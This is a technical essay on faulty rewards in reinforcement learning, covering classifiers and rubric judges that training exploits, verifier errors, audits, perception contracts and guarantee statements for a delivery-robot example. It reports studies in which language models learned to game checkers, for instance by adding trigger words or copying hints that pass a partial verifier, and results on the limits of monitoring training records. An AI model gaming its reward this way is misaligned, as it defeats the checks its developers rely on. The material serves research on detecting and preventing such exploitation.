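Rare events need a separate test. To show that a detector misses at most 1% of red-light violations, the designer must test it on about 300 real violations and find that it detects every one. If violations occur once in 1,000 steps, collecting that many takes about 300,000 steps. Staging them is quicker, but staged violations may be easier to recognise than the ones a trained robot commits.

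Adding a second sensor can greatly reduce the number of test samples needed, but only if there is good reason to think the two sensors fail independently. If two pickup sensors do, each can have a false-alarm rate of 0.45% per step, since 500 × 0.0045² is about 1%. About 670 clean samples per sensor would be enough to show this. But these samples provide almost no evidence about whether the sensors fail together, and showing directly that joint failures occur on at most 0.002% of steps again takes 150,000 samples. Using the smaller number therefore requires an argument about the causes of failure, such as the difference between a camera and a scale.

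In a very small world, testing a classifier on every possible input can replace sampling. A classifier with fixed weights that correctly labels all 640 pictures in Parac and Ardon's grid world will never make an error there, whatever the agent does. No one can list every image a robot might see on real roads, so its classifier has to be tested on sampled episodes. Those episodes have to resemble the ones that the finished policy will produce, but training keeps changing the policy.

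## What training against a classifier does to its accuracy

A classifier can become much less accurate while an agent trains against it, even if nobody changes the classifier. Its false positive rate is the share of wrong behaviours that it accepts, and training changes which wrong behaviours the agent produces. Any behaviour that earns reward becomes more common, including wrong behaviour that the classifier accepts.

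Suppose half of the delivery robot's trips are correct when training starts, and the classifier accepts every correct trip. It also always accepts one kind of wrong trip, which makes up 1% of the wrong trips, and always rejects the rest, so its false positive rate is 1%. In each round of training, the accepted wrong trips double relative to the rejected ones. Correct trips might also double relative to the rejected ones, or they might grow by only half per round because careful driving is harder to learn.

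| Round | False positive rate | Correct trips, if they double | Correct trips, if they grow by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 24% | 96% | 85% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 84% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% | 24% |

The false positive rate is the same in both cases because it is calculated only from wrong trips. In the first case its rise is harmless, because the rejected trips die out and the accepted errors never exceed 1% of all trips. In the second case the accepted errors grow faster than the correct trips, and by round 20 nearly every trip earns the full reward although only 24% deserve it.

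If the classifier instead accepted every wrong trip with a 1% chance, training would not favor any kind of wrong trip over the others, and the rate would stay at 1%. A test before training could easily fail to distinguish the two classifiers, because a random sample of 100 wrong trips has a 37% chance of containing none of the kind that the first classifier always accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) includes a similar caveat about its own tests of automatic checkers.

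### Errors that training can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built errors into an otherwise perfect checker. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on the question or on what the answer contains. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. The results were similar for systematic false negatives, because the models learned to avoid the answer format that the checker wrongly rejected.

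Systematic false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer earned the reward, so the model had little to learn from and stopped improving. The model also stalled when the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly". When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker.

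The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, and accuracy could collapse even when the false positive rate started very low. A checker that allowed more error on one side of the right answer than the other caused a collapse, while the symmetric version caused only a plateau, even though it accepted strictly more wrong answers. This is probably because training against an uneven tolerance pushes the model's answers away from the right one.

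Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models and found the same overall pattern. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, while systematic errors that it cannot trigger lower accuracy gradually or do little harm. In one study, incomplete tests for programming problems inflated the training reward but did not lower accuracy on new problems, and wrongly accepted programs were no more common after 800 steps. A judge's accuracy before training is still a rough guide to whether training with it will help. In another study, judges at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, and judges at least 92% accurate improved it. The evidence is narrow, though, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

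Even a flaw present from the first step may take a long time to matter. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a rubric reward. One judge scored the answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if it found a certain feature, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight settings, the policy began to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 steps. In the other two it never did. Exploitation started latest where the feature was least common among good answers early in training, although six cases are too few to establish a rule. One of the self-praise runs ended with a score of 36.1 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a run without the bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model.

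*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods of scoring robot behaviour. Researchers validate these methods by comparing their scores with human labels, by evaluating the policies trained with them, or by examining how the methods behave when a policy exploits them. A test on recorded trips shows only how well a method agrees with human labels.

### Exploitation of rubric judges

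Mahmoud and colleagues measured this with judges that nobody had deliberately corrupted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and an otherwise identical run with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

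A panel of three stronger models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect training. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked 300 test questions for criteria that the training judge credited now but not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by the rubric, that all three panel members rejected.

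| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed within 15–21% | stayed within 19–28% |

In medicine, the pattern with the weak judge was nearly the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The exploitation rate is a share of new credits, so it can't be compared directly with the judges' error figures from before training, and the 39% at the first checkpoint does not mean that the judge had already become worse. For GPT-4o-mini in medicine, the 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives sum to 100% with its 82.9% agreement with the panel, so they are shares of all verdicts, although the paper calls them rates. The conditional false positive rate, which is the share of failed criteria that the judge marked as met, depends on how many criteria the answers failed. It was about 15% (10.3/70)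 if they failed 70% of the criteria, and about 26% if they failed 40%.

The later rise in the false share of new credits does not prove it either. Suppose random errors add five false credits per 100 criteria between any two checkpoints. If the policy also earns eight genuine new credits early in training but only three later, the false share rises from 38% to 63% with no change in the error rate. The reward curves are better evidence, because the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had peaked, which constant error rates cannot explain. HealthBench scores, which a different model graded, also peaked at step 200 in training with the weak judge and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. In training with the strong judge, they kept most or all of their gain.

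The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with human experts on about 3,200 medical verdicts, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, within the panel members' range of 79.7 to 80.9. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3. This small difference before training gave little indication of how differently the two runs would end. Each configuration ran only once, so chance may explain some of the difference in outcomes.

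Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence with Qwen3-8B in *Rubric Dropout*. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same policy on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. On medical questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. If GPT-4o-mini were too generous by a constant amount, that would raise the scores it gave but could not make Claude's fall.

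Their remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut earns reward every time. This raised Claude's average score late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, but it only reduced the decline and did not stop it. Random omission also weakens static guarantees, because a checklist with a veto has no veto at the steps where it is left out. A designer who wants both random omission and the guarantees can always include the veto.

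More accurate labels also cannot make up for propositions that the rubric lacks. After the policy was trained with the strong judge in medicine, graders with the rubric preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions, while graders without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault.

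### Conjunctions hidden inside propositions

About a third of the answers the judges wrongly credited met only one of two required parts. This was the judges' most common mistake, even though their instructions were to return "true" only if the answer met every part.

The criterion "recommends a blood test and explains what it would show" is a single proposition in the skeleton, so an analyst can prove that an answer earns these points only if the judge reports that proposition. But because the "and" is inside the question to the judge, the static check has no label for an answer that recommends the test without explaining it, and cannot establish what such an answer earns. If the designer instead uses two propositions, a for recommending the test and b for explaining what it would show, and awards points only for a ∧ b, there are four possible labels, and the check shows that an answer labelled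 {a} earns nothing.

Training can also exploit a hidden conjunction. Suppose the judge credits 60% of the answers that only recommend the test and none of those that do neither. If 5% of failing answers contain the recommendation, the false positive rate is 3%. If training leads every failing answer to include it, the rate rises to 60%, even though the judge's error rate on each kind of answer hasn't changed.

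Splitting the criterion helps only if the skeleton requires both parts. Two checklist items with half the weight each would still give half the points for the recommendation alone. The judge can also wrongly credit b by itself. In 17.9% of the wrongful credits, it inferred a claim that the answer never stated.

The mix of mistakes barely changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, though the weak judge made about seven times as many. Studying a judge's mistakes before training may therefore show a designer which kinds to expect, but not how common they will become.

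### Two theories of faulty rewards

Rad and colleagues give a much more reassuring account of training with faulty verdicts. Let w be the share of wrong answers, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, w changes at the rate

−η × (TPR − FPR)/σ × w²(1 − w)²,

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. If TPR exceeds FPR, wrong answers die out, and errors in the verdicts only slow this down. If FPR is higher, wrong answers take over.

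To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems and flipped the correct verdicts at random. The model started at 12.8% accuracy. After two passes through the data, its accuracy was 20.8% with perfect verdicts and 14.6% or 16.0% when TPR − FPR was 0.3, depending on which kind of error was more common. Accuracy barely changed when TPR − FPR was 0, and fell to 0.2% when it was −0.1. The noisy runs were too short to show whether they would eventually match the run with perfect verdicts.

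The model assumes that all wrong answers have the same expected reward, which random flips guarantee. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) drops this assumption. It divides answers into correct answers, wrong answers that the verifier (the program that decides the reward) accepts, and wrong answers that it rejects. The verifier accepts every correct answer and never changes. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in infinitely small steps.

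Let P be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and Q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then P(1 − Q), which changes at the rate

(1 − Q)P′ − PQ′,

where P′ and Q′ are the rates of change of P and Q. Correctness falls whenever PQ′ is larger than (1 − Q)P′, and the reward rises at every such moment. For example, suppose the verifier accepts 80% of answers and a quarter of those are wrong. If P rises by one percentage point while Q rises by two, correctness gains 0.75 points from the first change and loses 1.6 from the second.

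Moya and colleagues also derive when Q grows. For each group of answers, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters makes that group more likely fastest. With C for correct answers, E for accepted errors and R for rejected answers, Q grows exactly when

(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + Q‖s_E − s_C‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also shifts the policy from correct answers towards accepted errors. The second term is never negative and grows with Q if the directions stay the same, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves. In a small simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong.

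They also tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right but errors among the others. The model first learned from examples, of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but accepted by the verifier, and 40% were rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct.

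TPR exceeded FPR even at the end of this experiment. The verifier accepted every correct answer, so TPR was 100%. Wrong answers made up 97.8% of all answers, and wrong answers that the verifier accepted made up 97.2%, so FPR was about 99.4%. This does not contradict Rad and colleagues, because their result compares correct answers with wrong answers that all do equally well. In the digit task, copying the hint earned as much as solving the problem, so the reward did not steer training toward solving it.

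Rad and colleagues' own model predicts that, among answers that earn the same reward, the one with the highest initial probability then eventually takes over. They derive this for several correct answers, but it would also apply to a wrong answer that always passes. Correct answers should therefore be compared with the *best-rewarded* wrong answer, which an average over all wrong answers can hide. Task difficulty also matters. If an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time and a trick always passes, the trick earns more reward on average, even if the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

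### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that monitoring training, however closely, cannot in general detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Their argument compares two worlds with the same questions, verifier, initial policy and random draws. In one, every accepted answer is correct, while in the other, some are wrong. The policy gives the same first answer in both worlds, the verifier returns the same verdict, and the training program makes the same update, so every later step is also the same. The two training records are therefore identical, even if they include all the policy's parameters and gradients, and any alarm computed from the record must go off equally often in both worlds.

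Two further results follow from this kind of argument:

- Even if a monitor can assume that accepted errors exist, it cannot reliably identify them. For any accepted answer, some possible pattern of correctness makes the monitor wrong at least half the time.
- No correction computed from the record can guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer. Swapping which accepted answers are correct leaves the record unchanged but reverses the effect of the correction. This also applies to penalties that keep the policy close to its starting point.

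A monitor can still work well in practice despite these limits on guarantees. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. Changes in this gap during training closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and computing it required no outside judge. The measure cannot guarantee anything, because it would be the same in both of the imagined worlds. It worked because the policy could follow the rubric when the rubric was in the prompt. In medicine, the panel gave those answers an average reward of about 0.81, far above what the policy earned without the rubric.

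### Audits as a correction to training

An audit determines whether an accepted answer is actually correct. For the delivery robot, a person could watch recordings of some rewarded trips. The simplest way to use the results is to adjust the policy to make the errors found less likely. But this can also make correct answers less likely, because correct and incorrect answers depend on the same parameters.

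Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the adjustment that would change how fast the total share of accepted answers grows, so any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. They prove that accepted errors become rarer and correct answers more common if the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces and the correction outweighs the pressure from the reward. The guarantee applies at each moment for exact gradients, which real training only approximates.

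In the digit task, the correction raised the final accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer, and to 95.2% with audits of a random quarter of them. Partial audits can work because a random sample still indicates, on average, which way to adjust the policy. However, the task was favourable because accepted errors were common from the start and every audit was right. If only one accepted answer in 1,000 is wrong, a batch of 100 audits will usually find no errors.

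Rewarding the agent correctly some of the time is less effective. Gupta and Joshi report that in the sums experiment of Egashira and colleagues, with a perfect checker at every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a perfect checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the words that fooled the faulty checker.

Designers can also retrain the classifier on the errors they find. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers retrained a judge on short texts that had fooled it. The average number of false positives during later training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had collapsed did so again. But a new search found other texts that fooled the retrained judges in 9–31% of cases. Retraining changes the classifier, so designers have to measure its error rates again.

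### Label constraints as evidence of error

In their impossibility proofs, Moya and colleagues allow every pattern of correctness that fits the verifier's verdicts, but they acknowledge that knowledge of the task can rule some patterns out. Reward designers often have such knowledge, for example a constraint on the labels. If g and h cannot be true at the same time, a report of {g, h} proves that at least one label is wrong. The designer learns this from the training record and the constraint, without an audit.

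The report doesn't show which label is wrong, but an audit can, so constraint violations are useful for choosing which steps to audit first.

Many errors break no constraint. If the robot spends a tenth of its time at home and false pickups are equally likely everywhere, this constraint exposes only about a tenth of them. If the robot is parked at the roadside, a false {g} followed later by a false {h} looks like a normal delivery. If the classifier misses a red-light violation, it outputs the same label as it would for a legal crossing.

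Constraints that span several steps catch more errors. Suppose the drive from the depot takes at least 40 steps, so any arrival reported sooner than that after a pickup must be false. If false arrivals occur independently on 1% of steps, checking for early arrivals catches about a third of the roadside robot's false deliveries and misses the rest, which come late enough to be plausible.

A designer can check a language-model judge for logical consistency by asking separately whether an answer contains A, whether it contains B, and whether it contains both. If the judge answers yes to "both" but no to B, at least one verdict is wrong. This check could expose many of the hidden-conjunction errors, but it requires extra queries and misses any case where the judge also wrongly answers yes to B.

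How the designer responds to violations affects how useful the constraint remains. Suppose a constraint exposes 90% of the accepted errors in the example at the start of this section, and the designer withholds the reward for those trips. If correct trips grow by half per round, the remaining accepted errors overtake correct trips around round 24 instead of round 16. The number of violations also falls towards zero, which could easily look like success. If the designer only counts violations and leaves the reward unchanged, training does not push the agent to avoid them, so the count stays informative for longer, but the exposed errors keep earning reward.

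## What a conditional guarantee is worth when accuracy is unknown

A static proof shows that the delivery robot earns nothing after a *reported* red-light violation. A sceptic can argue that such proofs are worthless:

1. A guarantee about a reward matters only as a claim about the world.
2. A claim about the world holds only if the labels are accurate.
3. Nobody knows how accurate the labels are once an agent trains against the classifier.
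4. Therefore, the guarantee gives no assurance.

A cap on total reward limits what training can reinforce, whatever the labels mean, so the first premise is false for such caps. A proof that no label trace earns a reward is also useful by itself, because it can prevent a pointless training run.

The second premise is stronger than necessary, because if the reward is monotone, only one direction of error about each proposition can cause an unearned reward. The detector for g could miss half of all real pickups without causing any unearned rewards.

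The third premise describes a team that does not measure accuracy. A designer can do so by stopping training, running the current policy and comparing the rewards with what happened. If 300 independent episodes contain no wrong reward, the designer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of that policy's episodes earn one, as calculated earlier. To be 95% confident that this limit holds at all of 20 checkpoints, the designer needs about 600 clean episodes at each, or 12,000 in total. People or independent instruments have to supply the true labels, because some errors cannot be found from the training record alone. This is expensive but possible, and a designer who deploys only the last checkpoint can audit just that one.

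The sceptic is right when a team has never measured how often real violations go unreported, because the proof then puts no useful limit on how much reward the robot can get by running red lights.

### Comparing two sources of failure

A wrong reward can come from a faulty skeleton or from wrong labels. The chance that at least one of these occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. If 5% of skeletons are faulty and static checks remove all of these faults, that sum falls by 5 percentage points, however often the labels are wrong.

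| Episodes with label failures | Bound before the checks | Bound after the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 1% |
| 60% | 65% | 60% |

The checks cut the bound by five sixths when the labels are good, but barely matter when the labels are poor. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the true failure rate in the second row falls only from 62% to 60%, because most of the episodes that a faulty skeleton would spoil fail anyway because of label errors.

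The 5% figure is realistic, since 6 of the 120 machines that a language model generated for Parac and Ardon were malformed. But real checks miss some faults. If they catch 80% of faulty skeletons, the first bound falls to 2% instead of 1%.

The two percentages also describe different kinds of risk. Training may tolerate label failures in 1% of episodes. But a faulty skeleton can spoil every episode of a training run, so the checks remove a 5% chance of wasting the whole run.

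*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same addition to combine different kinds of evidence about a system such as a self-driving car. Each piece of evidence gives a lower limit on the probability that some component behaves as required. If two requirements hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. A machine-checked proof counts as probability 1, so it adds nothing to the chance of failure. Tests and plain assumptions count as lower probabilities.

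Proofs of this kind are becoming quicker to write. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the proofs for an emergency-braking system by hand. For a drone system of similar complexity, they used the AI coding tool Claude Code and had the proofs in a few minutes. A separate program checks each proof, so an error by the AI cannot produce a false guarantee.

A proof also makes failures easier to investigate. Without one, an investigator who suspects that the robot's reward was unearned might have to check all 1,500 verdicts on g, h and v in a 500-step episode. With the skeleton, the investigator only needs to check the first report of g, the report of h that triggered the reward, and the verdicts on v in junctions. If the robot spent 10 steps in junctions, that is 12 verdicts, and if they are all right, the robot earned the reward.

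### Whether a proof invites too much trust

People who read "verified: no reward after running a red light" will probably take it as a claim about actual traffic rather than about the learned labels. A team that believes the problem is solved might skip its audits, in which case the proof would have made the system less safe. In the second row of the table, that team would be trusting a reward that fails in up to 60% of episodes.

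The usual reply is that designers should publish the assumptions with the proof. Vin and colleagues' tool does this automatically by printing a tree that traces each guarantee about the whole system back to the proofs, tests and assumptions behind it. In the braking example, the tree shows that a proof covers the software that orders full braking. The claim that full braking slows the car enough is an assumption, and Vin and colleagues assign it a probability of at least 99% with 99.9% confidence.

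Few researchers state their assumptions this explicitly. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) reviewed 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems such as cars and robots, and extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. The papers often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated those about neural networks explicitly. The objection is therefore a fair description of current practice. One simple improvement is to put the condition into the guarantee itself, for example by changing "no reward after a violation" to "no reward after a *reported* violation".

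### Perception contracts

Engineers who verify camera-guided cars and aircraft face the same problem. They can analyse the steering software, but it depends on a neural network that estimates the vehicle's position. One approach is to write a specification for the network's outputs and split the work into a proof and a test.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, call this specification a perception contract. For each true state of the vehicle, it gives a set of acceptable estimates. The contract must meet two conditions:

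- Conformance: the network's estimate always lies in the acceptable set.
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe if every estimate lies in the acceptable set, even if each is the worst one in it.

The algorithm builds a contract from data. It samples states and lighting conditions, records the network's estimates, and fits a centre and a radius for the set of acceptable estimates in each state. It then computes every path the vehicle could take under the contract. If some paths leave the safe region, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, discards some of the lighting conditions and tries again. If all paths from some group leave the safe region at some moment, it reports a counterexample.

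They tested this on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to land, starting its approach 2.3 kilometres away. After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions in which the aircraft was safe under the contract. All 30 test landings in these conditions stayed within the safety limits, compared with 2 of 10 in the conditions it had discarded. Some of the discarded conditions were surprising because they had nearly normal brightness, but glare from the sun at certain angles hid the runway markings from the network.

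However, the proof requires full conformance, and the network conformed in only 92.4% of the samples. In a second study, with a drone flying through gates, the figure was 72.4%. In the test landings, 98.6% of the aircraft's estimates conformed, but each landing involved about 1,000 estimates, so about 14 per landing violated the contract on average. Even so, 29 of the 30 landings stayed inside the region the proof predicted.

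A reward designer can use the same two conditions. A contract for the delivery classifier might require that a label not contain h unless the robot is at home and that it contain v whenever the robot runs a red light, but allow it to omit h anywhere. Tests measure how well the classifier conforms to the contract, and a static check over all the permitted labels establishes correctness. The designer can also exclude bad operating conditions, for instance by giving no reward at night. The program should then get the time from a clock, because the agent might learn to fool a classifier that detects darkness.

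Partial conformance is much more dangerous for a reward than for an aircraft. An aircraft drifts slightly after one bad estimate, and the next good estimate corrects it. With a reward machine, a single falsely detected arrival can end the episode with the full reward, before a later estimate can correct the error.

The measured conformance also applies only if the vehicle in use meets the same mix of states and conditions as in the samples, as Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge. When an agent's reward depends on the classifier, training can shift that mix towards the states in which the classifier breaks the contract, whereas an aircraft is not rewarded for finding the glare that confuses its network.

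Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use contracts while the vehicle is driving. Their program works out which true states could have produced the network's estimate, and the car acts as if it were in the riskiest of them. In 45 simulated driving scenarios where the original system had caused a safety violation, the program prevented the violation in 33. They attribute the other 12 to contracts that did not cover all of the network's errors. Trips in the corrected scenarios took 2.8% longer on average because the car drove more cautiously.

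The equivalent for a reward is to give it only if the agent has earned it under every plausible reading of the labels, as the two cautious detectors for a blue object did in an earlier example. This protects against errors the designer has allowed for. The 12 failures came from errors the contract did not include, and an agent trained on such a reward would be rewarded for finding more such errors.

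### Deriving what perception must get right

A contract starts from what the network does. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, start from what the rest of the system needs, and their method uses neither the network nor any data:

1. Check that the system is safe when perception is perfect. Any failure at this point is a fault in the controller or in the model of the vehicle.
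2. Let perception output anything at all, and find every way in which the system can fail.
3. Work backwards from the failures to find the outputs that perception must avoid.

The result is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety. It permits exactly the sequences of outputs that keep the system safe.

The example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction. When distance and heading were each divided into three ranges, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, but the assumption about the network's estimates needed 7. With 101 ranges for distance, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and computing the assumption took 82 seconds.

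The method also gives rules for single estimates. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right. Three of the nine possible estimates are then acceptable, including two that are wrong about the position or the heading, because all three make the controller turn left. These harmless errors are more evidence against the sceptic's second premise.

The first step applies directly to rewards, where it checks the skeleton with true labels. The second also works for a trained agent, because it allows perception to be wrong in any way at any time. An agent that seeks out errors can make the classifier break the derived assumption more often, but it cannot invalidate the derivation.

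The third step needs a change, because a reward machine's state can carry the effect of an earlier labelling error. Suppose the delivery robot must never receive an unearned reward, and the classifier has just falsely reported a pickup. The classifier can still prevent the unearned reward by never reporting h afterwards. The weakest assumption therefore permits the false pickup but then forbids a *correct* report that the robot is at home. To rule out unearned rewards, a rule for single labels would have to forbid reporting h without v at all, because a single label does not show whether an earlier report of g was false. The robot would then never receive a reward, even one it had earned.

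TaxiNet avoids this problem because its controller acts only on the latest estimate. For the delivery machine, the analyst can solve it by requiring that the machine never advance further than the robot actually has. A false pickup then counts as a failure immediately, and the rules become sensible. In both u₀ and u₁, the classifier must not miss a violation. It also must not report a false pickup in u₀ or a false arrival in u₁.

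Păsăreanu and colleagues also use the assumption as a monitor that stops the aircraft when the sequence of estimates might lead to a failure. They confirmed that the monitored system is always safe, but the chance that the monitor stops the aircraft at some point approaches 100% as the run gets longer, though more slowly when the network is more accurate.

For the delivery task, a monitor that reads only the reported labels would have to block every reward, because a false delivery can produce the same labels as a real one. The taxiing monitor can do better because it can use a model of how the aircraft responds to each command to rule out some possible true positions. A reward monitor would need similar knowledge, such as the shortest possible drive home from the depot.

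### Turning measured errors into a probability

Neither method gives the probability that the whole system fails when perception is only partly reliable. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, compute an interval for that probability. They studied a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle ahead. Their method has three steps:

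1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into ranges, or bins.
2. Count how often the network detects the obstacle in each bin, and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate. For 95% confidence in all the intervals together, divide the permitted 5% error equally among the bins.
3. Widen each interval. The count gives only an average over the bin, and the network may do worse at one end than at the other. A smooth curve fitted to all the data gives an estimate of how much the detection rate changes within the bin, and the interval grows by that amount in both directions.

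A program called a model checker then combines these intervals with a model of the car to find the lowest and highest probabilities of avoiding a crash across all detection rates inside the intervals. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between these two values, with the chosen confidence, provided that the actual detection rate changes no more within a bin than the curve does.

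They tested this with the object detector YOLO11 in CARLA, a driving simulator, collecting 181,000 detection results from 500 drives towards a parked car. In 500 further drives with the braking system on, the car crashed 330 times, so the true crash rate was probably between 62% and 70%. The method's interval contained this whole range for every bin width they tried. An earlier method that uses the measured detection rates without confidence intervals never did. Leaving out the third step worked only for narrow bins. The braking system was clearly bad, but an accurate estimate of its high failure rate is still useful.

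The same calculation works for a reward. The model checker would combine the delivery machine with error rates for g, h and v measured in different situations, and compute the highest probability of an unearned reward. If the analyst leaves the robot's actions free, this bound covers every policy, including ones that training has not yet produced. It therefore still holds if the robot moves to a situation where the classifier is weak.

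Whether this works depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a test includes 1,000 red-light violations, and the robot commits 990 of them driving forwards and 10 in reverse, when its camera cannot see the light. The classifier misses 10 of the forward violations and 9 of the reverse ones. With one bin for all violations, the miss rate is 1.9%, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 3%. But if training teaches the robot to reverse through every red light, the real miss rate rises to around 90%. With separate bins, the interval for reversing runs from about 51% to nearly 100%, so the analysis gives a warning before training starts.

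An agent can still exploit differences inside a bin. It is reasonable to assume that accuracy varies smoothly with the distance to a parked car, but a classifier might fail at a single junction because of a poster on a wall. That failure would hardly change the bin's average, and the third step would not widen the interval enough to account for it. The method also assumes that detections at a given distance are independent, so it does not account for an obstacle that the network misses in every frame. This probably mattered little in the braking study, where the obstacle was always the same red Toyota.

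### Checking whether old measurements still apply

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) separately quantify the risk that earlier measurements no longer apply. They build intervals for the error rates from the original data and prove a limit on the probability of failure. They then collect new data and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. The guarantee has two levels, as in "we are 70% confident that the system succeeds at least 90% of the time".

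In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. When conditions had not changed, the confidence that the old intervals still applied was between 65% and 78%. In ten versions with a large constant error in the estimates, that confidence was 0%, and the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes because they could not determine whether the old guarantee still held under those changes.

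A designer could repeat this check during training, using fresh episodes with true labels. But the method reports the median confidence over all states, so half of the states can fail without changing the median much. Training might concentrate the agent in the few states where the classifier is wrong, and the median could stay high while most rewards were false. Reporting the lowest confidence instead avoids this problem, but that value is often very low just because some states have little data. A better summary for rewards would probably weight each state by how often the current policy visits it and earns a reward there.

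### What a statement of assumptions should list

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin describe an assumption as a bridge between a model and the real system. If a guarantee holds for the model, and the assumptions hold for the model and the real system together, then the guarantee holds for the real system. They require an assumption to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be wrong. "The classifier misses at most 1% of violations in daylight" meets this requirement, unlike "the classifier is reliable".

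They ask researchers to be explicit about starting conditions, to describe and test the limits of sensing and perception, to be more precise about neural networks, and to report uncertainty in a structured way. For a learned reward, this means that a usable statement should list:

- the machine's start state and the real situation it represents;
- what the sensors can and cannot detect;
- the exact classifier, its thresholds, and whether it changes during training;
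- each error rate, with the situations it covers, the number of samples and the confidence level;
- what goes wrong if each assumption fails, which Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin also recorded for the papers they reviewed.

A trained agent makes one more item necessary: the policy that produced the test episodes.

### A model statement for the delivery task

The test results in this example are invented.

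The statement covers the four-state delivery machine, which reads definite labels and runs for at most 500 steps per episode. It applies to classifier version 3, which did not change during training, and to the policy at checkpoint 20, in dry daylight in one district. The robot has one forward-facing camera. Every episode starts in u₀ with no package on board.

Two claims hold for every label trace, as long as the program supplies one valid label per step and runs the machine unchanged:

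- The total reward of an episode is at most 1.
- The robot receives a reward only after a label has reported a pickup and a later label has reported an arrival, with no reported violation up to that point.

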